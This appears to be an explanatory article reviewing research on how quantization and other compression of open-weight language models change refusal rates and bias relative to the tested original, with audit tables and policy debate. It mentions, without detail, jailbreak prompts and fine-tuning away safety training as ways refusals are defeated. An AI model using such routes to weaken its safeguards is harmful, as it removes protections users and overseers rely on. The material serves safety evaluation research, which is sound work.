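# Should safety evaluations of AI models cover their quantized, merged and distilled versions?

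## How a tested model becomes a different model in use

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that multiplies and adds them. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of text while the developer's software adjusts each weight a little at a time until the output becomes useful. Before release, the developer usually runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model can help with dangerous tasks and how it behaves when someone asks it to. But people often use a different version of the model. It may be a quantized version, with weights rounded to save memory, a merged version, with weights blended with another model's, or a distilled version, which is a smaller model trained to copy the original's answers. Whether the test results still hold for these versions, and who should check,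 remains unsettled in AI policy.

### Original checkpoints and open weights

The original checkpoint is the model file that a developer trained and, normally, evaluated. It usually stores each weight as 16 bits, each a 0 or 1. With a closed model, that file stays on the developer's servers. Users send text and get text back, and the developer can watch for abuse, add filters or fix a fault for everybody at once.

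An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that most releases leave out the training code and data. They also stress that nobody can undo a release. A website can delete its copy of a model, but copies already downloaded remain, and a repaired version reaches only those who choose to install it.

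Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. A derivative is any model made from a released one by quantization, pruning, merging, distillation or fine-tuning. Compressed derivatives are those made to be smaller or cheaper to run, and most come from quantization.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. For example, four weights might be 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.45. Four bits can form sixteen patterns, enough to store each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, with one pattern unused. A step of 0.45/7, or about 0.0643, puts −0.45, the weight furthest from zero, at exactly −7 steps. The other three weights move to the nearest multiple of the step.

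| Original weight | Weight divided by step | Nearest whole number | Value after rounding | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.31 | 4.82 | 5 | 0.3214 | +0.0114 |
| −0.12 | −1.87 | −2 | −0.1286 | −0.0086 |
| 0.07 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.0643 | −0.0057 |
| −0.45 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.4500 | 0 |

The new file holds 5, −2, 1 and −7, plus the step, and the program multiplies each integer by the step when it runs. The effect of the small rounding errors depends on the inputs that the model multiplies the weights by. If all four inputs are 1, the errors partly cancel and the sum moves from −0.19 to about −0.193. If the inputs are 1, −1, −1 and 1, the errors add up and the sum moves from −0.09 to about −0.064, a shift nine times as large. A model performs billions of such multiplications for each word it produces, so the size of the rounding errors alone is not enough to predict how they affect its behaviour.

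Real formats work on larger groups. In a common one that Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes, each group has 64 weights, and the group's own scaling numbers add half a bit per weight. A "4-bit" file therefore takes 4.5 bits per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights the arithmetic is simple:

- at 16 bits, 8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes;
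- at 4.5 bits, 8 billion × 4.5 = 36 billion bits, or 4.5 gigabytes.

An ordinary laptop can hold the smaller version in memory but often has difficulty with the larger. Actual file sizes are close to these figures. llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, uses a single-file format called GGUF. The guide to its *quantize* tool lists Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 14.96 GiB at 16 bits and 4.17 GiB at 4.46 bits (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte).

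Some quantization methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model, record which weights meet large inputs, and round those weights more carefully. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, both need calibration data. For GGUF files it is optional. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) explains that llama.cpp turns the statistics from the text into an "importance matrix", which it uses to decide how heavily to count each rounding error when it chooses the scales.

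Two people can round the same weights to the same number of bits and end up with different files. This section therefore uses "build" to mean one particular quantized file, defined by its source model, method, settings and bit width. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a person would need to know to reproduce a file labeled "INT4", a common name for 4-bit weights, including the checkpoint, the method, the group size, the calibration data, the layers left unrounded, and the software and hardware that run the file.

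### Pruning, merging, fine-tuning and distillation

Pruning deletes weights or entire layers, which are the stages of the model's calculation. In llama.cpp it is an option on the quantization command, so it needs no training, but developers who prune heavily often train what is left of the model to recover some of the lost quality.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. The models normally need the same internal layout, so people tend to merge models derived from the same base model. Ready-made software can do this with one command and no training. The merged model is usually as large as each of the originals.

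Fine-tuning continues a model's training on additional data, such as medical notes or conversations in a language the developer neglected. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training did.

Distillation, the most laborious of these methods, trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Unlike with the other methods, the student may contain none of the teacher's weights. It often starts as another developer's small model and learns to answer like the teacher.

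Rounding, pruning and merging matter most for the policy question because people can do them to a model already on their disk without a laboratory or the developer's permission.

### What a safety evaluation measures

"Safety" covers several measurements that can change independently. One is dangerous capability, which is whether the model can do something harmful at all, such as break into a computer network or talk someone through a step in making a pathogen. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and contrasts it with a propensity, which is what the model tends to do. For example, a model may be able to explain how to build a bioweapon but still refuse to.

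The most common measure of inclination is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model declines. Honesty and bias are also inclinations. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a programming model, reports on inclination separately from dangerous capability, and the only inclination it tests is whether the model gives answers that contradict what it learned in training. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) adds sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

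An evaluation can also test how well a model's safeguards hold when somebody works against them. A tester may use a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around refusals) or write the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. If the weights are open, the tester can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Some developers already separate this work from capability testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which provides for "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limit of what a model can do, followed by a "safeguards evaluation" of the protections around it.

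Compression could plausibly lower dangerous capability and make the other measurements worse. Rounding makes each calculation less exact and pruning removes some calculations, so skill tends to fall, including skill at dangerous tasks. Refusal takes little skill and depends largely on the first few words of the reply. Kaya cites earlier research that traces refusal to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. Suppose a model gives a 51 per cent chance to opening with "I can't" and 49 per cent to opening with "Sure", and the software always picks the likelier opening. A rounding error that moves two percentage points from the first to the second reverses the answer, but barely changes the model's average performance on ordinary text. The same kind of error could equally push a borderline case towards refusal, and starting to refuse harmless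 requests is also a defect.

Calibration does not obviously help. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, observes that people choose calibration data to preserve capability, and that the data contain no information about bias. The procedure therefore uses its limited precision to preserve the weights that capability depends on, and fairness survives only if it happens to depend on the same weights. Distillation has a similar weakness, since a student model trained only on a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems gets no examples of refusals to copy.

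### From the developer to the user

A tested model can become a different one in a few steps, as with Llama 3.1 8B, the example in llama.cpp's guide. Meta trained the model and published the 16-bit weights on Hugging Face, a hub from which people download models. Safety tests are usually run on this original checkpoint, before its release.

A quantizer, who may be a volunteer or work for a hub, then downloads the weights, converts them to GGUF with one command and rounds them with a second. A page on Hugging Face can do the same without any software to install. The European Commission uses the term "downstream modifier" for someone who changes a model that another party released. If quantizers test anything, they generally test quality. According to llama.cpp's guide, the usual metrics are perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and a related statistic that compares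 the rounded model's predictions with the original's. Neither metric counts refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes the same order of work, with quality tests first and direct safety tests later, if at all.

The quantizer then uploads the build to a hub, perhaps Hugging Face again or the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Users now depend on provenance, the record of which model a file came from, who made it and how. In the hub pages and file metadata that she examined, Patodiya found no record that anybody had tested whether the file worked, let alone whether it was safe. Another person can then download the build, alter it and upload the result under a new name. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) shows this cycle in a diagram with no path leading back to the developer. The llama.cpp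 tool has an option to round weights that have already been rounded, with a warning that this can severely reduce quality.

Some users run the file on their own machines. Patodiya cites an internet-wide scan that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language-model services open to the public. Others go through a host, a company that runs models on its servers and sells access to them. A host may quantize the model again to cut costs, and its customers may see only the model's name. The chain ends with the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the model to use, whether or not they changed it. For example, a clinic that builds an appointment assistant on a hosted model is a deployer. If its staff look up the model's safety results, they will most likely find Meta's, which are for a file the clinic has never run.

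### What the two sides disagree about

Ferrara holds that a test result is valid only for the artifact that the testers ran. The practical demands that follow are fairly modest. Evaluations should record the file's precision and configuration, and somebody should recheck quantized builds for bias in open-ended answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* sets a stricter rule, that organisations that deploy models should approve a build only for the software, hardware and kinds of task on which they measured it.

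Toh and Jain also argue that evaluations do not transfer to derivatives, but they rely on studies in which people deliberately removed safety training from open-weight models for a few hundred dollars. Those studies do not show that ordinary rounding of a model's weights has a similar effect. Toh and Jain propose keeping the most capable models off public download, which would do nothing about the derivatives already in circulation.

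The first argument against testing every version is that there are too many for any developer or regulator to retest. The llama.cpp guide lists 23 quantized levels for Llama 3.1 8B alone, the choice of calibration data creates further variants, and model hubs hold millions of models. The burden also matters legally. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* notes that European Union law binds regulators to proportionality, so the evaluations they require must yield useful information without burdening providers excessively.

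There is also an argument that most of this retesting would be wasted. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, advises developers to consider the full range of variants that a release makes possible and to test for the worst of them. To do this, the developer fine-tunes its own model for harm, as an attacker would, and measures the result. A quantized copy of the original weights is usually weaker than the original, so it should be less dangerous than that worst case. For models well behind the frontier, the framework asks only for lighter checks. It still lists quantization, pruning, distillation and merging among the changes that a model's safeguards should withstand.

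This reasoning is strong for dangerous capability, because someone who wants the most capable version for an attack can download the original. It is much weaker for unintended changes, such as a laptop copy becoming more biased or readier to help with something harmful, because a worst-case test does not measure how the ordinary file behaves in ordinary use. The measured ceiling also depends on how hard the developer tried to find it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to testing open-weight models. Of the 37 model families it reviewed, one met all four and most met none.

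If bit width or a quality score reliably predicted which builds would behave differently from the tested model, a developer could test a few representative files and apply the results to the rest. Without such a predictor, a tester has to run the specific build people will use.

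## Two audits in which the usual scores missed a change

People who quantize a model usually check that it still writes well, so that quality score would be the most convenient predictor of a safety change. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, tested this on small models in June 2026 and found that the score fails as a predictor. In August Ferrara reported that compressed models passed the usual refusal and bias tests, yet about a quarter of their open-ended answers contained a stereotype. Both results bear on whether compressed models need retesting, but each is weaker in places than it looks from the headline numbers.

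### Fifty-one builds of six small models

Kadadekar used six models with between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights: two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models, two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's phi-2. Each has GGUF files at six or seven levels, from 16 or 8 bits per weight down to about 2.5. All six also have a 4-bit GPTQ version, and all but phi-2 have an AWQ version. Of the 51 files in total, six are baselines for the other 45. The two largest models have 8-bit baselines, so for those two the comparison cannot show any damage from going from 16 to 8 bits.

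Every file answered 735 quality prompts, including ordinary tasks such as summarising a text or writing code. The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference text. The safety test had 468 prompts: 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts, 50 questions that invite a common falsehood, and 198 multiple-choice questions about social groups. The refusal rate combines the harmful requests and the jailbreaks. Banterhearts, a project that works mostly on consumer hardware, covers the same 51 files in *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026). The report lists 220 refusal prompts per file, so one prompt moves the rate by almost half a percentage point.

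Under Kadadekar's rule, a file is a hidden failure if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 percentage points (22 prompts) while its quality score falls by no more than 2. A file with the same drop in refusals is a near case if its quality falls by more than 2 points but no more than 5. Nine files meet the rule and one is a near case. The table shows their changes in percentage points, with refusals counted in two ways. The count Kadadekar tabulates comes from software that looks for typical refusal phrases, and the count from Banterhearts comes from an AI judge.

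| Build | Quality score | Refusal, keyword count | Refusal, AI judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not given |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
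| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not given |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GGUF Q2_K (near case) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The worst case is Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ. The 16-bit model refused 206 of the 220 prompts by keyword count and the GPTQ version refused 56, while the quality score went up. Someone who screened on quality would have approved the GPTQ version and might have thought it an improvement.

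By contrast, the refusal rates of GGUF files at the Q5_K_M level, about 5.5 bits per weight, moved by at most 2.7 points by the AI judge's count and 3.2 by keywords across all six models in Banterhearts' companion report, *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026). Bit width does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.2 1B kept far more of its refusals at Q3_K_S, about 3.5 bits, than with either 4-bit method.

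In the other four AWQ and GPTQ files, all Qwen models, refusal fell by 14 to 48 points. Quality also fell by about 13 points in the two built from the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen, so an ordinary quality check would have caught those two.

Kadadekar also tested whether quality and safety move in a consistent direction, computing the correlation within each model for 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In all 36, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For example, BERTScore and refusal fell together for Qwen2.5 1.5B (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but moved in opposite directions for phi-2 (−0.69). These figures are rough, with only seven or eight files per model, but a relationship that reverses from one model to the next can't be used to clear an untested model.

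### How firm the falls are

The keyword count measures refusals poorly because it searches for about 15 phrases and misses many polite or indirect refusals. The 8-bit Mistral 7B refused 24 per cent of the prompts by the keyword count and 91 per cent by the AI judge's count. Banterhearts found that the two counts differed by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 files. Quantization makes this worse because it often changes how a model words its refusals, which the keyword count then records as a loss of safety.

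On the AI judge's figures, all three GGUF cases drop below the 10-point threshold, and the largest fall shrinks from 68 points to 44. Kadadekar had a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with the first judge on 90 per cent of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. This agreement is reassuring about the judges, but less so about the GGUF cases, whose place in the table depends on the keyword count.

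Banterhearts estimates that, with its sample size, the refusal test can reliably detect only falls of about 18 points or more. Only the top five rows of the table show falls that large, and those five also lost more than 20 points by the AI judge's count. The audit's strongest evidence therefore comes from five 4-bit files made from three models, the largest of which has 3.2 billion weights.

Even these five are hard to interpret, because the AWQ and GPTQ files ran in Transformers, a Hugging Face software library, while the baselines ran in Ollama. Banterhearts used the same prompts and templates in both, but without a 16-bit refusal run in Transformers, we can't tell how much of the fall in refusals came from the rounding and how much from the software. The rise in quality scores is another reason for caution. Banterhearts attributes it to the models writing long, fluent answers to harmful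 requests they would once have refused. But the quality prompts were mostly ordinary tasks, so this explanation holds only if the original models refused or hedged on those.

Other tests of the same two methods found much milder effects. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) measured the share of safe answers to an English set of jailbreak prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 83.3 per cent to 80.6 with AWQ and 78.7 with GPTQ. For Gemma 7B, it rose slightly with both. These models are larger than the ones whose refusal collapsed, which may explain the difference. AWQ and GPTQ do not always break refusal, so Banterhearts' advice never to use them in safety-critical applications goes further than the evidence. A duty to test such files before release is much easier to defend.

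Kadadekar acknowledges the audit's limits. It tested no model above the 7-billion-weight class, and Kadadekar makes no claim about models with 13 or 70 billion weights. Both judges were AI systems. The prompts were single English messages, so the audit did not cover long conversations in which a user gradually overcomes the model's refusals.

It does give useful figures on cost. Generating the safety answers for all 51 files took about 35 hours on a graphics processor, and the first judge needed another 15. That is roughly one hour per file, on processors that rented for $0.77 an hour for the larger of the two. For models of this size, then, retesting a single build is cheap, and the objection that there are too many to retest is about their number.

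### A warning sign in the wording of refusals

Kadadekar also tried to build a screening test to pick out the files most in need of a full safety check. It was based on the idea that when a model starts to refuse less often, its remaining refusals become less uniform. A model that nearly always began its refusals with "I can't assist with" starts to open them in many different ways and at greater length.

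The Refusal Template Stability Index, or RTSI, combines four measurements:

- the share of refusals that begin with the model's most common opening;
- the share whose opening appears only once;
- how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings;
- their average length.

For each one, the tester takes the size of the change from the baseline and rescales it so that the largest change in the study counts as 1 and the smallest as 0. With φ for a rescaled change and w for its weight, the index is

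RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each weight is proportional to how strongly that measurement correlated with loss of refusal in the 45 files. An index under 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. In Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, the share of the most common opening fell by 34 points, the share of one-off openings rose by 41 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens (words or parts of words). Its index is 0.43, which is high risk.

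The index works well on the study's own data. It places 23 of the 45 files in the low-risk group, and none of the ten hidden or near cases is in that group. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out each file in turn and recalculated the weights from the rest. However, the thresholds come from the same 45 files, and catching all ten cases is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 per cent. The share of one-off openings alone catches nine of the ten. Kadadekar warns against using the index on other models without recalibrating it.

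To calculate the index, a tester still has to run both the original and the build on harmful requests and collect the refusals, and at that point could simply count them. The index used 100 prompts per file and the full safety test used 468, so the index could help decide which builds get the longer test.

Looking inside the models worked even less well. The internal direction that earlier research links to refusal was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ file Kadadekar examined, including files that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. Its similarity to the original was above 0.97, where 1 is identical.

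### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara's August article draws on a longer paper, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026). He worked mainly with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, in versions from 16 bits per weight down to about 1. He gave them standard tests of refusal, multiple-choice bias and knowledge, then an open-ended test of 320 prompts in eight languages. In one prompt, a landlord asks for help with tenants who are behind on rent, some students and some middle-aged. The question doesn't call for a generalisation about either group, and an AI judge decides whether the answer makes one.

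| Qwen3.6-27B, per cent | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Multiple-choice bias questions answered without bias | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
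| The same answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

The gap between the bias scores is real. A model can give the unbiased answer to 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and still introduce a stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers.

The table does not show that compression caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the 16-bit model. If that model also produces them in about 24 per cent of its answers, the problem lies with the 16-bit model and with the tests that missed it. To support his statement that quantized models reach users "measurably more biased", Ferrara would need the 16-bit model's figure for comparison.

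The nearest substitute comes from a smaller check on five other model families. With Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, their rates were between 20 and 30 per cent in both the 8-bit and 2-bit versions. Every change between the two levels was within the margin of error, though that margin was wide because there were only 60 answers per version. In Kadadekar's audit, 8-bit files stayed close to their originals on refusal. If the same holds for bias, most of these stereotypes were probably there before compression.

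A separate test gives better evidence that heavy compression adds some bias. Ferrara had versions of Qwen continue passages from another bias benchmark, CEB, producing about 960 answers at each compression level. Claude Sonnet 5 rated 13.5 per cent of the 4-bit version's continuations as biased, and 23.0 per cent of the 2-bit version's. Qwen3-8B's ratings gave much lower figures at 4 bits but also showed a rise. This comparison starts at 4 bits too, so a laptop user cannot learn from it whether a 4-bit file is more biased than the original.

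The choice of judge matters a great deal. On a sample of 160 answers, Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-8B's verdicts correlated with neither. Ferrara's finding about reasoning also relies on Qwen3-8B as the judge. By its count, letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the stereotypes in Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference in Google's Gemma-4-31B. Ferrara concludes that no rule should prescribe a particular remedy. That seems sensible, although the evidence for it comes from the judge that disagreed with the other two.

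### Why refusal might survive when other habits do not

Ferrara explains the different results by how narrowly a model makes each choice. Let m be the margin, meaning the lead that the unbiased continuation has over the stereotyped one in the model's internal scores. Rounding the weights adds noise of typical size σ to that lead. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance that it reverses the choice is

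Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Removing one bit doubles the rounding step, which doubles σ.

Suppose that at 4 bits a refusal has a margin of 4σ and an open-ended answer has a margin of 0.5σ. The chance of a reversal is about 0.003 per cent for the refusal and 31 per cent for the open-ended answer. At 3 bits the noise is twice as large, and the chances rise to about 2 and 40 per cent. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, which should give refusals a wide margin, but they rarely train models to keep stereotypes out of advice to a landlord.

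This theory is plausible, but it predicts that stereotypes become more common as bits are removed, and Claude Sonnet 5's figures on the main test are nearly flat. Ferrara treats the rise as provisional. The theory must also be consistent with Kadadekar's results, in which refusal was the behaviour that collapsed. Perhaps small models refuse by narrower margins, or perhaps AWQ and GPTQ disturb them in ways that would not appear in Ferrara's builds, which used neither method.

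### What the average hides in multiple-choice tests

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) found that multiple-choice tests can detect bias from compression, despite what Ferrara's results might suggest, at least in smaller models and if the tester follows each question separately. The study used 12,148 questions from BBQ, the same benchmark behind Ferrara's multiple-choice score. The questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is always that nobody can tell. For example, an item might describe an old man and a young man and ask which of them was forgetful.

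Three models answered every question five times at each of five precision levels, for a total of 911,100 answers. Rath and Maliakkal then selected the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype in five attempts. The table shows how many of those questions drew at least one stereotyped answer after quantization, along with the rise in perplexity (higher is worse).

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity rise, 4 bits | Perplexity rise, 3 bits |
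|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Unlike Ferrara's main test, this one has a full-precision baseline, so it shows a change from the original. Some of the shift must be due to chance, since a question that drew no stereotype in five attempts might draw one in the next five even without quantization. The 8-bit column suggests chance accounts for less than one per cent. The change is small at 4 bits and large at 3.

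Perplexity ranks the models in the wrong order for this damage. At 3 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose much less than Qwen's, yet almost three times as large a share of its questions became biased. A limit on perplexity that suited one model would therefore mislead for the other. This is a better argument than Rath and Maliakkal's claim that standard quality measures miss the damage. Their claim goes too far for the 3-bit files, because anybody would notice an 83 per cent rise in perplexity.

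In the other direction, the 3-bit versions chose the stereotype less often on questions where the original usually chose it. If 100 answers become biased and another 100 stop being biased, the average doesn't change. Rath and Maliakkal recount that in February 2026 Hua, Lotfi and Chen reported this kind of cancellation across 10 models and 13 bias benchmarks, and linked the reversals to questions on which the model was already uncertain. An unchanged average can therefore hide a worse result for one social group and a better one for another.

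This disagrees with Ferrara's result, in which the BBQ score barely changed even at about one bit. He tested a model several times larger, used a different rounding method, and reported only the average. Any of these could explain the difference, and nobody has yet run both kinds of analysis on the same files.

### Earlier audits

Earlier studies had already raised the suspicion that quality scores miss safety changes. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) was an early broad study of trustworthiness under compression. Kadadekar cites it among the work showing that trustworthiness can change while general usefulness holds up. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu et al., 2024) tested both pruning and quantization. According to Rath and Maliakkal's account of this literature, pruning can make a model produce less toxic text, probably because the model writes worse in general, while also strengthening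 its stereotypes about social groups. Someone who measured only toxicity would have concluded that such a model was safer.

Kharinaev and colleagues extended the work to 66 quantized variants in 2025 and, according to Ferrara, documented a decline in alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to the behaviour its developer trained into it. The results on bias are more mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used 13 benchmarks and, by Ferrara's summary, found slightly more stereotyping under aggressive quantization, less toxicity, and no change in the sentiment of the text.

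A host can even change a model's refusals without altering its weights, so two services running identical files could give users different protection. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results in a cache, which hosts sometimes compress to save memory. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* tested the effect of this compression on eleven models with up to 72 billion weights. Mistral 7B lost 15 per cent of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent.

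### Which scores can stand in for which

A low quality score is a good reason to reject a build, but a high score is weak evidence that the build still refuses harmful requests. A regulator who accepted BERTScore as evidence of safety would have approved all five of the clearest failures in Kadadekar's audit.

The original model's refusal rate is a reasonable estimate for some builds. In that audit, the refusal rates of 16 GGUF files at Q5_K_M or above changed by less than 3 points, as scored by the AI judge. A developer could probably test one or two such files and apply the result to the rest, at least for models of similar size. The estimate is much less reliable for 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions of small models, and for anything at 3 bits or below. Those builds need their own refusal test, scored by a better method than keyword matching.

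Refusal rates and average multiple-choice scores cannot replace a test for bias in open-ended answers. Ferrara asks policymakers for better records of the tested configuration and for rechecks of quantized builds for this bias. He also wants any test suite used for certification to include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.

The request for better records has the strongest support and takes almost no effort to meet, although the article overstates one reason for it. Ferrara writes in the article that labels understate a build's compression by a factor of 3 to 14. But in his paper, most of the files he measured contain 11 to 40 per cent more bits per weight than their labels imply, so they are less compressed than advertised. Better records are still needed, because labels are unreliable whether they understate compression or overstate it.

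Open-ended tests in several languages are useful whether or not compression makes bias worse, so the evaluation of the original model should include them too. The case for repeating them on every quantized build is weaker. It rests on the CEB result and on Rath and Maliakkal's smaller models, and in both the clearest damage appears below 4 bits. Anyone who rechecks a build will need the original's score on the same prompts for comparison, and the developer, who is already testing the original, could publish that score for everyone to use.

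## A controlled test of what 4-bit rounding does to refusal

The 4-bit builds that lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's audit ran in different software from their originals, so rounding may not have caused the whole drop. In November 2026, Kaya, of the University of British Columbia, tested the effect of rounding alone on three small chat models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. The tests mainly used the default 4-bit format of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Rounding changed refusal in two of the three models, raising it in one and lowering it in the other. The direction depended on the exact pattern of rounding errors in the file, so nobody could have predicted it from the number of bits.

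### Why one changed answer proves little

Kaya used a paired design, giving the original and the build the same prompts and comparing their replies prompt by prompt. An AI judge labelled each reply by whether it did what the user asked. Comparing the labels gives the shift, which is the change in the share of prompts the model complies with, and churn, which is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. If ten refusals become compliant answers and ten compliant answers become refusals, 20 labels have changed but the shift is zero.

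Some change in individual replies is normal, and Kaya measured how much by testing 8-bit builds. An 8-bit build predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, so it serves as a null comparison, a change that should not affect refusal. On 562 harmful requests, the 8-bit builds of the two Qwen models reproduced the original's reply exactly only 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and Llama's 35 per cent. The judge's label changed for 10 per cent of prompts in Llama and Qwen2.5-3B and 3 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Yet the share of harmful replies changed by little more than one percentage point in any model, which is within the margin of error.

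Labels flip like this because a tiny change in the weights can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, as with "I can't" and "Sure" in the earlier example, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Flips in the two directions roughly cancel, so the rate barely changes.

Labels can also change when the weights do not. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely word). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts changed label at least once. Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely word, 5 to 12 per cent changed label, partly because of small arithmetic differences between runs and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Requests for copyrighted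 text were by far the least stable and prompts about self-harm the most stable, so a test's noise depends partly on its mix of prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a higher temperature also made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones.

A few examples of a quantized model answering prompts that the original refused are therefore poor evidence that quantization weakened its refusals, because an 8-bit version with an unchanged refusal rate would produce such examples too.

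### Four hundred new jailbreak prompts

Kaya first compared the original and 4-bit models on 200 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. Llama's 4-bit version complied 14.5 percentage points less often than the original, and Qwen3-4B's complied 10 points more often. Kaya then tested both findings on 400 prompts set aside for that test. The table shows Llama's results, with partial compliance counted as compliance.

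| Number of prompts | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

Compliance fell from 180 of the 400 prompts (45.0 per cent) to 139 (34.8 per cent), a drop of about 10 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 14. Of the 67 prompts whose label changed, 54 went from compliance to non-compliance and 13 went the other way. The statistical test uses only these 67, because the other 333 give no evidence about direction. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in two million tries. The compliance rate of Llama's 8-bit build changed by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

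The 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 per cent of them against the original's 9.5. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as the original did. Rounding seems to have made the model more sensitive to the style without making it better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison and treats it as exploratory.

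Qwen3-4B's 10-point rise shrank to 3.8 points on the new prompts and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Without the second set of prompts, Kaya would have reported a large loss of safety, much of which was probably due to chance.

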